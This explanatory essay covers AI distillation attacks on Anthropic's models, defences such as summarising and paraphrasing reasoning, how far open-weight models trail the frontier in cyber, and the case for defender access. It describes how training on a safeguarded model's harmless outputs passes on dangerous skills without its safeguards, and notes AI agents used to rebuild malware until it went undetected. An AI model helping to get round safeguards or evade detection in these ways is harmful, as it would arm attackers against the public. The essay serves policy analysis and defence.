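Other companies can train their own models on a family's outputs, a practice called distillation, which in effect adds models to the family that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories have run covert distillation campaigns since it first described the problem in February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided that they make the model trained on them noticeably better at high-risk work.

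Anthropic found in its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous cyber or biology abilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about either subject. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an open model only on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks.

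Runtime safeguards stop a public model from giving dangerous answers, but not from demonstrating the general reasoning behind them. A student model trained on its outputs can learn that reasoning, and it has none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that the skills would spread further if the student's developer released its weights.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much skill the student models gained. Anthropic's claim that general material can carry dangerous skills is more convincing because an experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues also suggests this, though several of them work at Anthropic too.

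What outsiders can copy depends largely on which models in the family are on public sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, and the campaigns it describes targeted Opus models. Anthropic has tried to make outputs less useful for training by summarising the model's reasoning and paraphrasing some of the text the model writes between actions. In Anthropic's tests, these defences clearly reduced what a student model gained in coding and cyber, but the results in biology were mixed. ai.rud.is reports that in mid-July the paraphrasing covered only Fable 5, and that Anthropic did not yet consider the defences highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them.

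### How much time holding back can buy

Even if nobody copies a sibling, open-weight models will eventually reach its level. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored on cyber tests where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in a finding from October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

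These figures put a rough limit on the benefit of holding back a sibling. If open models trail the frontier by g months, and the sibling is as skilled as the frontier was L months ago, an open model should match the sibling in about

g − L months

If the gap g is six to seven months, suppressing the skill in a sibling that equals the newest flagship gains six to seven months before an open model matches it. If the sibling is four months behind the flagship, the benefit falls to two or three months, and if it is eight months behind, an equally skilled open model probably exists already. The estimate assumes that the gap stays about the same and that overall cyber scores reflect the skill in question. The second assumption may fail because an open model may be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as Opus 5 was.

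Even a few months can give defenders time to find and fix flaws. In July, open models also hadn't caught up with the upper rows of the ledger. The US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model in cyber when it came out, was still less capable than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8, so its safeguards were restricting skills that no downloadable model yet had.

Safeguards on a closed model in the family do little to stop someone who can run an open model with the same skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each.

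Developers could use the existence of open models to excuse the risks of their own. If every company argues that its cheaper model adds little to what others already offer, the total risk can grow while each company's share looks small. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by committing the company to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when it thinks they add little to the overall danger. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

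### The case for giving defenders access

The best argument against holding siblings back is that defenders need them too, since a model that finds flaws can help the people who fix them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh this benefit when they manage cyber risk. Vetted programmes such as Glasswing reach large organisations most easily. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software, or a hospital with two IT staff, is more likely to use a cheap model that is on general sale.

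Opus 5 suited such users well in July because Anthropic let anyone search source code with it. Blocking those searches would have hurt defenders more than attackers who could run an open model. The Firefox result strengthens the argument, because defenders have less time to test and install a fix if attackers can turn that fix into an exploit for $1,000.

But attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from the same tool. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to find many, write the patches and get people to install them. AI can also help attackers undo defensive work. The espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected.

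The case for broad access is therefore strong for finding flaws in source code and much weaker for writing exploits. It is weaker still for dangerous biology, where no equivalent of a software update can protect a population. After reviewing several cases of dual-use research in September, Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biology skills was through programmes for trusted users. By that standard, making Opus 5 generally available was questionable.
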